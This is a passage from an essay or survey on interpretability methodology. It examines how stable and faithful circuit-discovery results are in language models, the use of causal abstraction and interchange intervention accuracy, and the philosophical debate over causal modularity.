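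Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-2 small's agreement circuit was identical in all 100 bootstrap searches and had an error of only 0.08, while its IOI circuits had an average overlap of 0.67. A search can also repeatedly return similar circuits that match the full model poorly. The Llama models' agreement circuits were about as stable as GPT-2 small's IOI circuits, with average overlaps of 0.66 and 0.69, but they gave a different output from the full model on at least 75% of prompts, compared with 11% for the IOI circuits.

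Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight circuits in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit meets this criterion.

### Changing the settings

The researcher also has to choose how to estimate importance, how to combine scores across prompts, and what to substitute for the activations outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on the instruction-following Llama model and compared each circuit with the median one. The lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on greater-than.

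The IOI figure isn't strong evidence, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The greater-than result is more interesting because six of the seven circuits, including the median one, had almost the same error (0.19 or 0.20), yet the other five of those six overlapped with the median circuit by only 0.086 to 0.571.

A larger experiment on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small varied all the settings together and produced 330 circuits. Of the network's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The searches consistently selected edges from the same small part of the network, but which of those edges they selected varied from one search to another.

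Some settings affect what a circuit discovery method tests as well as which circuit it finds. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's representation of each token, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. These circuits don't necessarily contradict each other, because an edge may matter for large disturbances and not for small ones. A claim about a circuit should therefore include the noise strength when it states which interventions it covers.

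### Overlap by chance

Two circuits chosen at random would still share some edges. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges and each circuit contains 100 of them. Each edge in the first circuit has a 10% chance of being in the second, so the circuits share about 10 edges. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 10 = 190 distinct edges, and the Jaccard index is 10/190, or about 0.05. In general, random circuits with A and B edges in a network of N edges share about AB/N edges.

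Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If each contained 500 of the 1,000 edges, chosen at random, they would share about 250, and the index would be 250/750, or 0.33. An index of 0.3 would therefore be slightly below chance for circuits of this size, although it would be well above chance for the small ones.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with little overlap by finding one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. By the formula above, chance would give about 46 shared edges and an index of 0.019. The second search therefore reused about twice as many edges as random selection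 would, despite the penalty, but more than 90% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

### No mechanism, or many subgraphs?

Low overlap between the circuits found in repeated searches could have either of two explanations. The network may have no compact mechanism for the task, so each search returns an artifact of its data and settings. Alternatively, many subgraphs may express the same mechanism, which exhaustive searches of toy networks have shown can happen.

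Collecting more data doesn't show whether the circuit is unique either. With enough prompts, the estimated averages barely change between samples, so a search with fixed settings and no randomness of its own will nearly always return the same circuit, even if many others are equally good. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit.

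Testing what the circuits do is more informative. If each circuit is an artifact of its own sample, it should do badly on the data that produced the others. If all of them express one mechanism, each should work on all the data, and swapping internal states between the conditions should not change how the model computes its answer. A researcher who claims that the network contains several independent pathways also needs to remove them separately and together in the running model.

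Chen and colleagues' two circuits show why that last claim needs its own test. Each circuit performed perfectly when every other edge was set to zero. But when they removed the first circuit's edges and kept everything else, including over 90% of the second circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Either much of the second circuit's performance depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the network is switched off. In both cases, the second circuit is not an independent route that the full model can use when the first is removed.

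### Phantom specialization

The copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to separate structure from function. Each prompt contains six tokens, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model should continue with the sixth. This rule is the same for all tokens, so a difference between circuits for common and rare tokens need not reflect a different task.

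They divided tokens into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixes the bands. For each of the five conditions, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

Two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model but only 0.385 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, at 0.763 and 0.366. These overlaps are all well above chance, which is about 0.18 in the smallest model, where circuits keep 31% of the edges, and 0.014 in the largest, where they keep 3%. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was small but statistically reliable in every model. From structure alone, one could reasonably have concluded that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

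To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. Transfer efficiency, their term for the gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own band, was 97% in the largest model and lowest in the smallest, at 81%. They call this combination of different structure and shared function *phantom specialization*.

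Only about 1% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches for their band, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to all conditions. By a separate measure of importance, the band-specific edges also tended to lie at or beyond the selection cutoff, where small differences in score determine which edges are kept.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models, without using the circuits. They took the residual stream at the end of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band gave the same result to within 0.4 percentage points.

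Some of their results fit less well. In the largest model, circuits for common tokens were only 72% accurate on rare ones, while circuits for rare tokens were 92% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-token circuits were larger and contained most of the common-token circuits' edges. Band-specific edges also helped their own band by an extra 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros removed this advantage, but it also reduced the three largest models' accuracy to almost zero, leaving little to compare.

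Their circuits also treat an edge as the same at every token position, so the transfer test could miss a difference if rare and common tokens used that edge at different positions. With those reservations, the copying results are good evidence for one mechanism with many subgraphs. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement supports the same conclusion, with transfer efficiencies of 94–99%.

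### A control with two different routes

A test that never detects real specialization would label every case of specialization as phantom, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two truly different routes to the answer. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule the model must follow. Under one cue, it must find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token that came next. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the final token in a table it memorized in training.

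They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the two rules used different parts of the network. If they did, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers should damage copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers should do the reverse. Six models passed this check.

In these six cases, the same procedure found that circuits for different routes differed in function as well as structure. Circuits from repeated searches on one route had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different routes overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected by chance for circuits of their size. Adding the edges specific to one route did not help on the other (transfer efficiency −0.056).

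The control makes the negative result on token frequency more convincing, although small networks trained for the purpose may separate their routes more cleanly than a pretrained language model would. It also shows that a raw overlap score is not very informative. The two routes are known to be different, yet they overlap by 0.211, more than the 0.041 overlap between the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the IOI task.

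### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on which edges the researcher leaves unpatched. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those 50 edges. Edge-level evaluation patches the other 49, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

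Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions at both edge level and source level. The source-level score was 85 percentage points higher than the edge-level score in the largest model and 22 points higher in the smallest. A set of edges that can barely do the task in isolation may therefore look nearly complete at source level, because that evaluation restores the missing connections.

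Source-level evaluation is acceptable when the claim is about components. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% is a source-level score, since they kept the full output of every head in the circuit at its chosen positions. It supports the claim that those heads are nearly sufficient when the MLP blocks are running, but not that any particular set of connections between them is sufficient. Comparing two lists of edges requires edge-level scores, because different lists that involve the same heads get identical scores at source level.

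### Consensus over repeated searches

The simplest remedy for instability is to run the search several times and keep the edges that recur. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this with different settings. It calculates importance scores once, prunes the network under several configurations, and gives each edge a stability score equal to the share of configurations that keep it. The consensus circuit contains only the edges that every configuration keeps. According to *CIRCUS*, this circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all configurations but retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. However, every configuration uses the same importance scores, so an error in those scores can affect all the circuits.

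Requiring unanimity can also remove a needed signal when edges can substitute for one another. Suppose two edges carry the same signal, the circuit needs only one of them, and each of five searches picks one at random. All five pick the same edge with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Otherwise, a unanimous consensus includes neither edge and the circuit loses the signal. A majority vote always keeps exactly one edge.

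This may be what happened in the copying experiment. The edges common to all five conditions achieved 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but only 14% in the largest. Including every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Majority voting can still fail when three or more edges are interchangeable, because there may be no majority. A consensus circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test, even if every circuit that went into it has passed one.

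Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This takes a lot of compute with ACDC, and finding their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

### Certified Circuits

Agreement between a few searches doesn't guarantee that the next one will agree. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for small changes to the dataset. Its procedure deletes each example with probability p, runs any chosen discovery method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. The procedure certifies a component as in the circuit if more than a share τ of the searches include it, and as out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

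The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose someone edits r examples by adding, removing or replacing them. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all the examples affected by the edits, and the search sees the same data as it would have without them. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts with a share above τ keeps its majority as long as

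τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this. In their image experiments, Anani and colleagues mostly used a deletion rate of p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit can then lower the share from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two edits could lower it to 0.31, so the radius is 1. Raising p to 0.99 would increase the radius to 59, but each search would then use only about 1% of the examples. Large radii are therefore practical only with large datasets.

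The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because it relies on a random sample of deletions. It applies to the majority vote, so a new search on the edited dataset that again required 95% agreement could still abstain on some components. Storing and reusing intermediate results keeps the computation for the 1,000 searches to about 2.4 times that of one.

Certification also made circuits smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 13% of the edges while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit used 30%, and both reached 100% accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary ones.

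The ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks, because the full model's accuracy was only 78%. On a set of especially difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%. Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on the crocodile class. As with S2 hacking, a circuit that does much better than the model is a poor explanation of what the model does.

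The certificate covers edits to the dataset, but not a different discovery method, corruption or pruning rule. It also doesn't show that a circuit is correct, because a discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same ten edges would be certified at any radius.

### CEAP and three kinds of variance

Wu and colleagues divide circuit variability into three kinds that call for different remedies. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt, and Wu and colleagues consider it mostly harmless.

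To reduce resampling variance, they propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Both CEAP and EAP-IG move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Let aₖ be an activation at step k, and gₖ the gradient of the output metric with respect to it. The two scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀)/K × Σ gₖ

CEAP: Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient, which treats the activation as changing by the same amount at every step. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's actual change at that step.

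The difference can reverse the ranking of two edges. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1, and the output is the sum of two parts. The first edge carries a = x² and contributes a², so patching it changes the output by 1. The second carries b = x and contributes 0.8b, so patching it changes the output by 0.8. With very small steps, EAP-IG gives the first edge a score of 2/3 (the average of 2x²) and the second a score of 0.8, which ranks them in the wrong order. CEAP gives them scores of 1 and 0.8, which match the effects of patching.

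Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate parts like this, CEAP always ranks edges correctly, while EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly. A transformer's residual stream is such a sum, but later components process it in more complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't cover the whole network. It is also about the order of the scores, not directly about how much they vary between samples.

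The evidence that CEAP's circuits vary less under resampling is therefore experimental. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on every pair of samples. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, and were about as faithful.

Better scoring can't remove rephrasing variance if the network really handles different templates in different ways. That may be why the circuits for Wu and colleagues' two groups of agreement templates hardly overlapped. Méloux and colleagues found a higher overlap, 0.80, for paraphrased prompts, but they averaged importance over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase agreement prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. The abstract on the conference website for Wu and colleagues'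 paper calls it "impossible" to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, while the full paper's abstract says only that it "may be challenging". The weaker wording is easier to defend until someone runs each group's circuit on the other group's prompts, because low overlap can also occur when there is only one mechanism.

By contrast, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats differences between paraphrases as noise. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted prompts. It averages the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, then looks within each layer for a few directions that account for most of the variation across prompts. Heads and MLP weights score highly if they contribute a lot to those directions and the layer's gradients point consistently the same way. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads were all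 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. If the paraphrases don't share a mechanism, however, averaging over them can produce a stable circuit that describes no single prompt accurately, so the transfer test should come first.

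## Scoring how many what-if questions the account answers

A circuit that turns up in every search may still not run the algorithm that researchers attribute to it. Causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when one causal model correctly simplifies another, lets researchers score the algorithm by intervening on its intermediate steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The score is the share of tested what-if questions that the algorithm answers correctly, so it comes closer than faithfulness does to measuring depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense.

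### Alignments and interchange interventions

A high-level causal model is the algorithm written as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others. A simple model for the IOI task has a variable P, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names introduced. The model's rule is that the answer is the name in the other position. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables.

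An alignment links the two models by assigning each high-level variable a group of activations and a function that translates those activations into the variable's value. The groups can't overlap, and the alignment leaves out any remaining activations. For P, a natural choice of group is the output of the S-inhibition heads.

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a matching change to the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the activations aligned with one variable in the base run with those from the source run. The researcher also makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

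Let the base be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where P is "second" and the normal answer is "Mary". Let the source be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", where P is "first". Switching P to "first" changes the algorithm's answer for the base to "John". The network's answer matches the algorithm's if the network now gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

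Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

The sum runs over n pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b, s) is the algorithm's, and 1[…] equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

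Geiger and colleagues define IIA more generally, as an average over a probability distribution of interventions. This avoids counting infinitely many interventions, but the score then depends on the chosen distribution, as specificity does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network if IIA is 100%, and otherwise does so only approximately. A perfect score on a sample of swaps is weaker evidence of exact abstraction, since untested swaps could still fail.

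On a small enough task, a researcher can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues used a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 ways to swap the result of one check and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both results from separate sources. They set a small network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed by computer that the network and the algorithm always agree. Language tasks have far too many inputs to try every swap, so researchers have to sample.

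### An average that hides a boundary

Suppose a researcher has 100 IOI prompts, 50 from each of two templates. Any prompt can be the base or the source, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs.

| Base and source | Pairs | IIA | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same template | 5,000 | 0.95 | 4,750 |
| Different templates | 5,000 | 0.55 | 2,750 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 0.75 | 7,500 |

The account answers what-if questions very well within each template but poorly between templates, perhaps because the network signals the position of the repeated name differently in each. The overall score of 0.75 averages the two results, so it doesn't show where the account holds.

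The overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. With 90 prompts from one template and 10 from the other, 82% of the pairs would share a template, and IIA would rise to 0.88 without any change in the network.

Even an IIA of 0.55 overstates how well the algorithm predicts the effects of swaps between templates. P has only two values, so if both are equally common in each template, the base and source have the same value in half of the pairs. For those pairs, the algorithm implies that the swap changes nothing, so they are not testing interventions. If the network gives the right answer on all of them, its accuracy on the other half is 0.90 within templates but only 0.10 between them, which means that swaps between templates rarely change the answer as predicted. A researcher should report IIA separately for the pairs where the answer ought to change.

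### Questions that the score leaves out

IIA uses only activations that some input produces, because the alignment doesn't assign a meaning to any others. It therefore doesn't test what would happen if a head's output doubled, and the scaling and blending tests that Hitchcock and Woodward's theory requires have to be done separately. IIA also compares only final outputs, so a swap can count as a success even if it disturbs a later step of the algorithm without changing the answer.

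The size of the intervention matters too. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested simplified versions of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. Asiaee swapped each of those units with some fixed probability and recorded how often the simplified and original networks gave the same answer.

| How the network was simplified | 10% chance of swapping each unit | 50% chance of swapping each unit |
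|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |

A researcher who tried only small swaps would have called both simplifications nearly perfect. Both sets of scores are correct, but they apply to different what-if questions, so researchers who report IIA need to state how much of the network the swaps replaced.

Then there is sampling error. For n independent tests scored from 0 to 1, Asiaee uses a standard bound on the distance between the measured average and the true one:

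margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The margin holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 1,000 independent tests give a margin of about 0.04. The 10,000 pairs in the example aren't independent, because each of the 100 prompts appears in many of them. Using each prompt only once would leave 50 independent pairs and a margin of 0.19. Reusing prompts usually helps, but far less than having 10,000 independent pairs would, so writing more prompts is better.

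The bound also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. The bound is invalid if the researcher stops when the score looks good. Asiaee replaces it with confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a researcher can check the results at any time.

Asiaee also allows researchers to search for failures, provided they reweight the results. If one kind of swap makes up 10% of the stated distribution but 50% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and every other result gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average still estimates the score under the stated distribution.

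### Sensitivity to the ablation method

How a researcher sets an activation can matter as much as which one they set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found no two were the same. They then varied the method on Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. Its published faithfulness was 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

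Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages also lowered the score, but this effect was statistically clear only for whole heads. The median score was well over 100% for ablating edges at specific token positions, the method Miller and colleagues thought best matched the original hypothesis.

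The order of averaging and dividing also changed the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

I think these faithfulness scores differ because each method tests something different, not because the scores are arbitrary. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a written program, so the correct algorithm was known. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary when its activation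 is replaced with one from another input, which leaves that information intact, but essential when the activation is replaced with zeros, which destroys it. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation when an IOI circuit should include the components that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation when it should include only those that determine which name.

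Since then, researchers have proposed that claims should state the method behind them. Joshi and colleagues ask for a stated intervention class, and Asiaee asks for a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, with a confidence interval for the score. Asiaee applied this to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by patching their clean activations into corrupted runs. Every circuit restored 96–97% of the clean logit difference on average, and about 110 samples were enough to certify that the three-head circuit restores at least 90%.

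That certificate covers only the number, not the mechanism. The three heads are name movers, which write the answer, so restoring their output restores the answer regardless of how the model selected the name to copy. Asiaee also caps each score at 1, so a patch that overshoots the model's logit difference still gets a perfect score. The scoring therefore would not penalize a circuit for doing better than the model, as Wang and colleagues' circuit does on TripleIO prompts. Asiaee acknowledges that certification doesn't show whether an account captures the causal structure of interest.

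### Many accounts with perfect scores

Two different accounts can both answer every tested question correctly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tried to identify which of these the network used, and where.

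Méloux and colleagues first listed every subnetwork that computes XOR by itself, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each one with logical operations that fitted their activations. They found 45,543 consistent labellings, an average of about 536 per subnetwork. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that gave an IIA of 1. They found 159 such alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

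As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the accounts to one either.

XOR is an unusually easy test to pass, which makes these numbers less striking. Apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, it has only four inputs, so any one variable can be tested on only 16 pairs of base and source, and a wrong account has few chances to fail. Networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had fewer valid accounts, at least up to four operations. Some of the accounts may also be compatible with each other. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places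 as two incompatible explanations, but a network that passes a value from one layer to the next holds it in both.

The problem persists in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. They accept that language models may be different but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why.

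A pragmatic reply is that an account that predicts and controls the network is good enough, even if it isn't unique. Woodward and Hitchcock's theory partly supports this, since two accounts that answer all the same what-if questions in the same way are equally deep. But two accounts can agree on every swap researchers have tried and still disagree about an untried one. If only one of them gives a neuron a role, ablating that neuron may show which is right. Méloux and colleagues also suggest using stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every component an account leaves out, and testing each account against several criteria at once.

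### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

If a network spreads a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, swapping whole neurons won't isolate it. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and reverse the function. Distributed alignment search learns this function by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm implies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used such swaps to look for causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca.

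The search usually considers only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
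- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies the input that produced it. The alignment function can therefore look up the input, run the algorithm on it, and choose activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer.

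Sutter and colleagues also showed that such functions can be learned in practice. They took Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the IOI task, and aligned them with an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. IIA reached 100%, even though these networks don't satisfy the last assumption of the theorem. If an alignment can score 100% on an untrained network, the same score on a trained network is not, by itself, evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

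The usual defence is to restrict the function. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, IIA for the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. With a more complicated function, IIA was nearly perfect from the start. There is some independent reason to prefer rotations, because attention heads read the residual stream through linear operations and so can use information that a rotation can isolate. But there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a search restricted to rotations could miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance an alignment's complexity against its accuracy.

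Testing on held-out swaps is necessary but may not be enough, depending on how they differ from the training swaps. The 100% scores on untrained models were from held-out data. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues made sure that no name appeared in both the training and test prompts, and IIA was low. A held-out test should therefore use new pairs and also change something the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names or the template.

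Repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the network also helps. If the same kind of function reaches an IIA of 0.90 there and 0.95 on the trained network, training accounts for very little of the score. Reporting both scores at several levels of complexity would show readers how much the alignment contributes.

The objection is weaker against Wang and colleagues' patches of the position signal, because they swapped the outputs of whole heads and did not train a function to make the swaps succeed. They still chose which heads to patch, so another set of heads might pass the same test.

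### Combining several algorithms

A network can also get an IIA of 0.75 by using one method on some inputs and another on the rest. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) handled imperfect scores by finding the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeded. This is very strict, since a single failed swap between two inputs means they can't both be in the set. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) relaxed the requirement by allowing different algorithms for different inputs.

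Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately in the network's activations, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, it was partly accurate to say that the network had already added two of the numbers, and more accurate for X + Y than for the other two pairs.

One account, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, had perfect IIA at every layer. Its only intermediate variable is the total X + Y + Z, which it outputs. Swapping everything that determines the answer makes the network give the source's answer, so the account's predictions are always right, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how specific the account is.

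Their measure is strength, the share of inputs for which the account claims more than the trivial model does:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

To build a combined model, Pîslar and colleagues choose a minimum IIA and score each algorithm on every pair of inputs. A pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of its swaps succeed. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps work and add them to a group in that order, stopping before the group's average falls below the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to the trivial model.

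The gain from combining algorithms was clearest on a second task, evaluating logical expressions, which had 64 possible inputs. With a minimum IIA of 1, one combination covered 88% of the inputs, while the algorithms in it each covered less than half. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the minimum to 0.8, the single algorithms covered every input, so combining them no longer helped. A claim can therefore cover more inputs if it is allowed to be less accurate, and reporting coverage at several minimums shows how much accuracy is traded for coverage.

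Strength measures how many inputs an account covers, not how many what-if questions it answers. In the example with two templates, one algorithm with one alignment covers all 100 prompts at a minimum of 0.75 but only about 50 at 0.95. Giving each template its own variable restores full coverage at 0.95. But the minimum applies only within each group, so the combined account has been tested on only 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs. The rest are swaps between templates, which no longer count against it.

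A combined model also needs a rule for assigning inputs to groups. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of a model that adds in a different order depending on whether X is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or above 6. Anyone could apply that rule to a new input before testing it. But their search selects inputs by how well the swaps worked, so the resulting groups need not follow any such rule. That matters less when the search has covered all 64 possible inputs. On a language task, new prompts keep arriving, and we can't use a list of the prompts on which each algorithm worked to predict which algorithm will work on the next one.

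## Testing whether a component keeps its role when other parts are changed

Swapping one head's output while everything else runs normally shows what that head does in an intact network. Claims about circuits often go further, for example that the name mover heads supply the answer on IOI prompts whatever the other heads are doing. Testing such claims requires changing the other parts too. Philosophers disagree about whether we can always change one part of a causal system without changing the rest.

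### Modularity and a toaster

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, call a set of causal equations modular if, roughly, one could override any one equation by intervening on the variable it determines, without changing the others. For example, nailing a barometer's dial in place overrides the equation for its reading without changing the equation for storms.

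Hausman and Woodward tie modularity to causation because people use causes to manipulate effects. If moving a barometer's dial also altered how air pressure produces storms, we couldn't tell from a change in the weather whether the dial causes storms. Woodward's definition of an intervention rules this out by requiring interventions to leave the relationships between the outcome and its other causes unchanged. Hausman and Woodward also use modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, on which many methods of causal inference rely. It says that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from any variables except its effects.

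Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies that many causal systems are not modular. She mainly argues against the view that every effect has its own cause that can set it to any value without disturbing anything else. For example, a toaster's lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it separately, but the lever still causes it to move. Cartwright adds that if all causal systems were modular, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

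Hausman argues in defence that the lever is only part of the complete cause. The rack's movement also depends on helping factors such as the bolt, and on nothing jamming the rack, and the electrical circuit doesn't depend on all of these. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the machine a toaster of this design, not one of the causes at work inside it. Interfering factors don't help Hausman either, because they often destroy the connection between cause and effect instead of adjusting the effect.

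Cartwright also denies that we need modularity to test causal claims. Suppose turning a dial by one unit raises X by 1 and Y by 5, and we know from blocking X that the dial raises Y by 2 through other routes. Raising X by 1 must therefore raise Y by the remaining 3, even though we had no way to change X without also affecting Y through those other routes. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by giving the control group a placebo, which balances the psychological effects of receiving treatment across the two groups.

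Cartwright (2002) continued the dispute in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward conceded that her comments exposed gaps in their argument. They reconstructed it, but weren't persuaded by some of her criticisms. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the Markov condition would conflict with our expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) argues that their argument from modularity is invalid. Reformulating modularity would make it valid, but perhaps without adding much insight.

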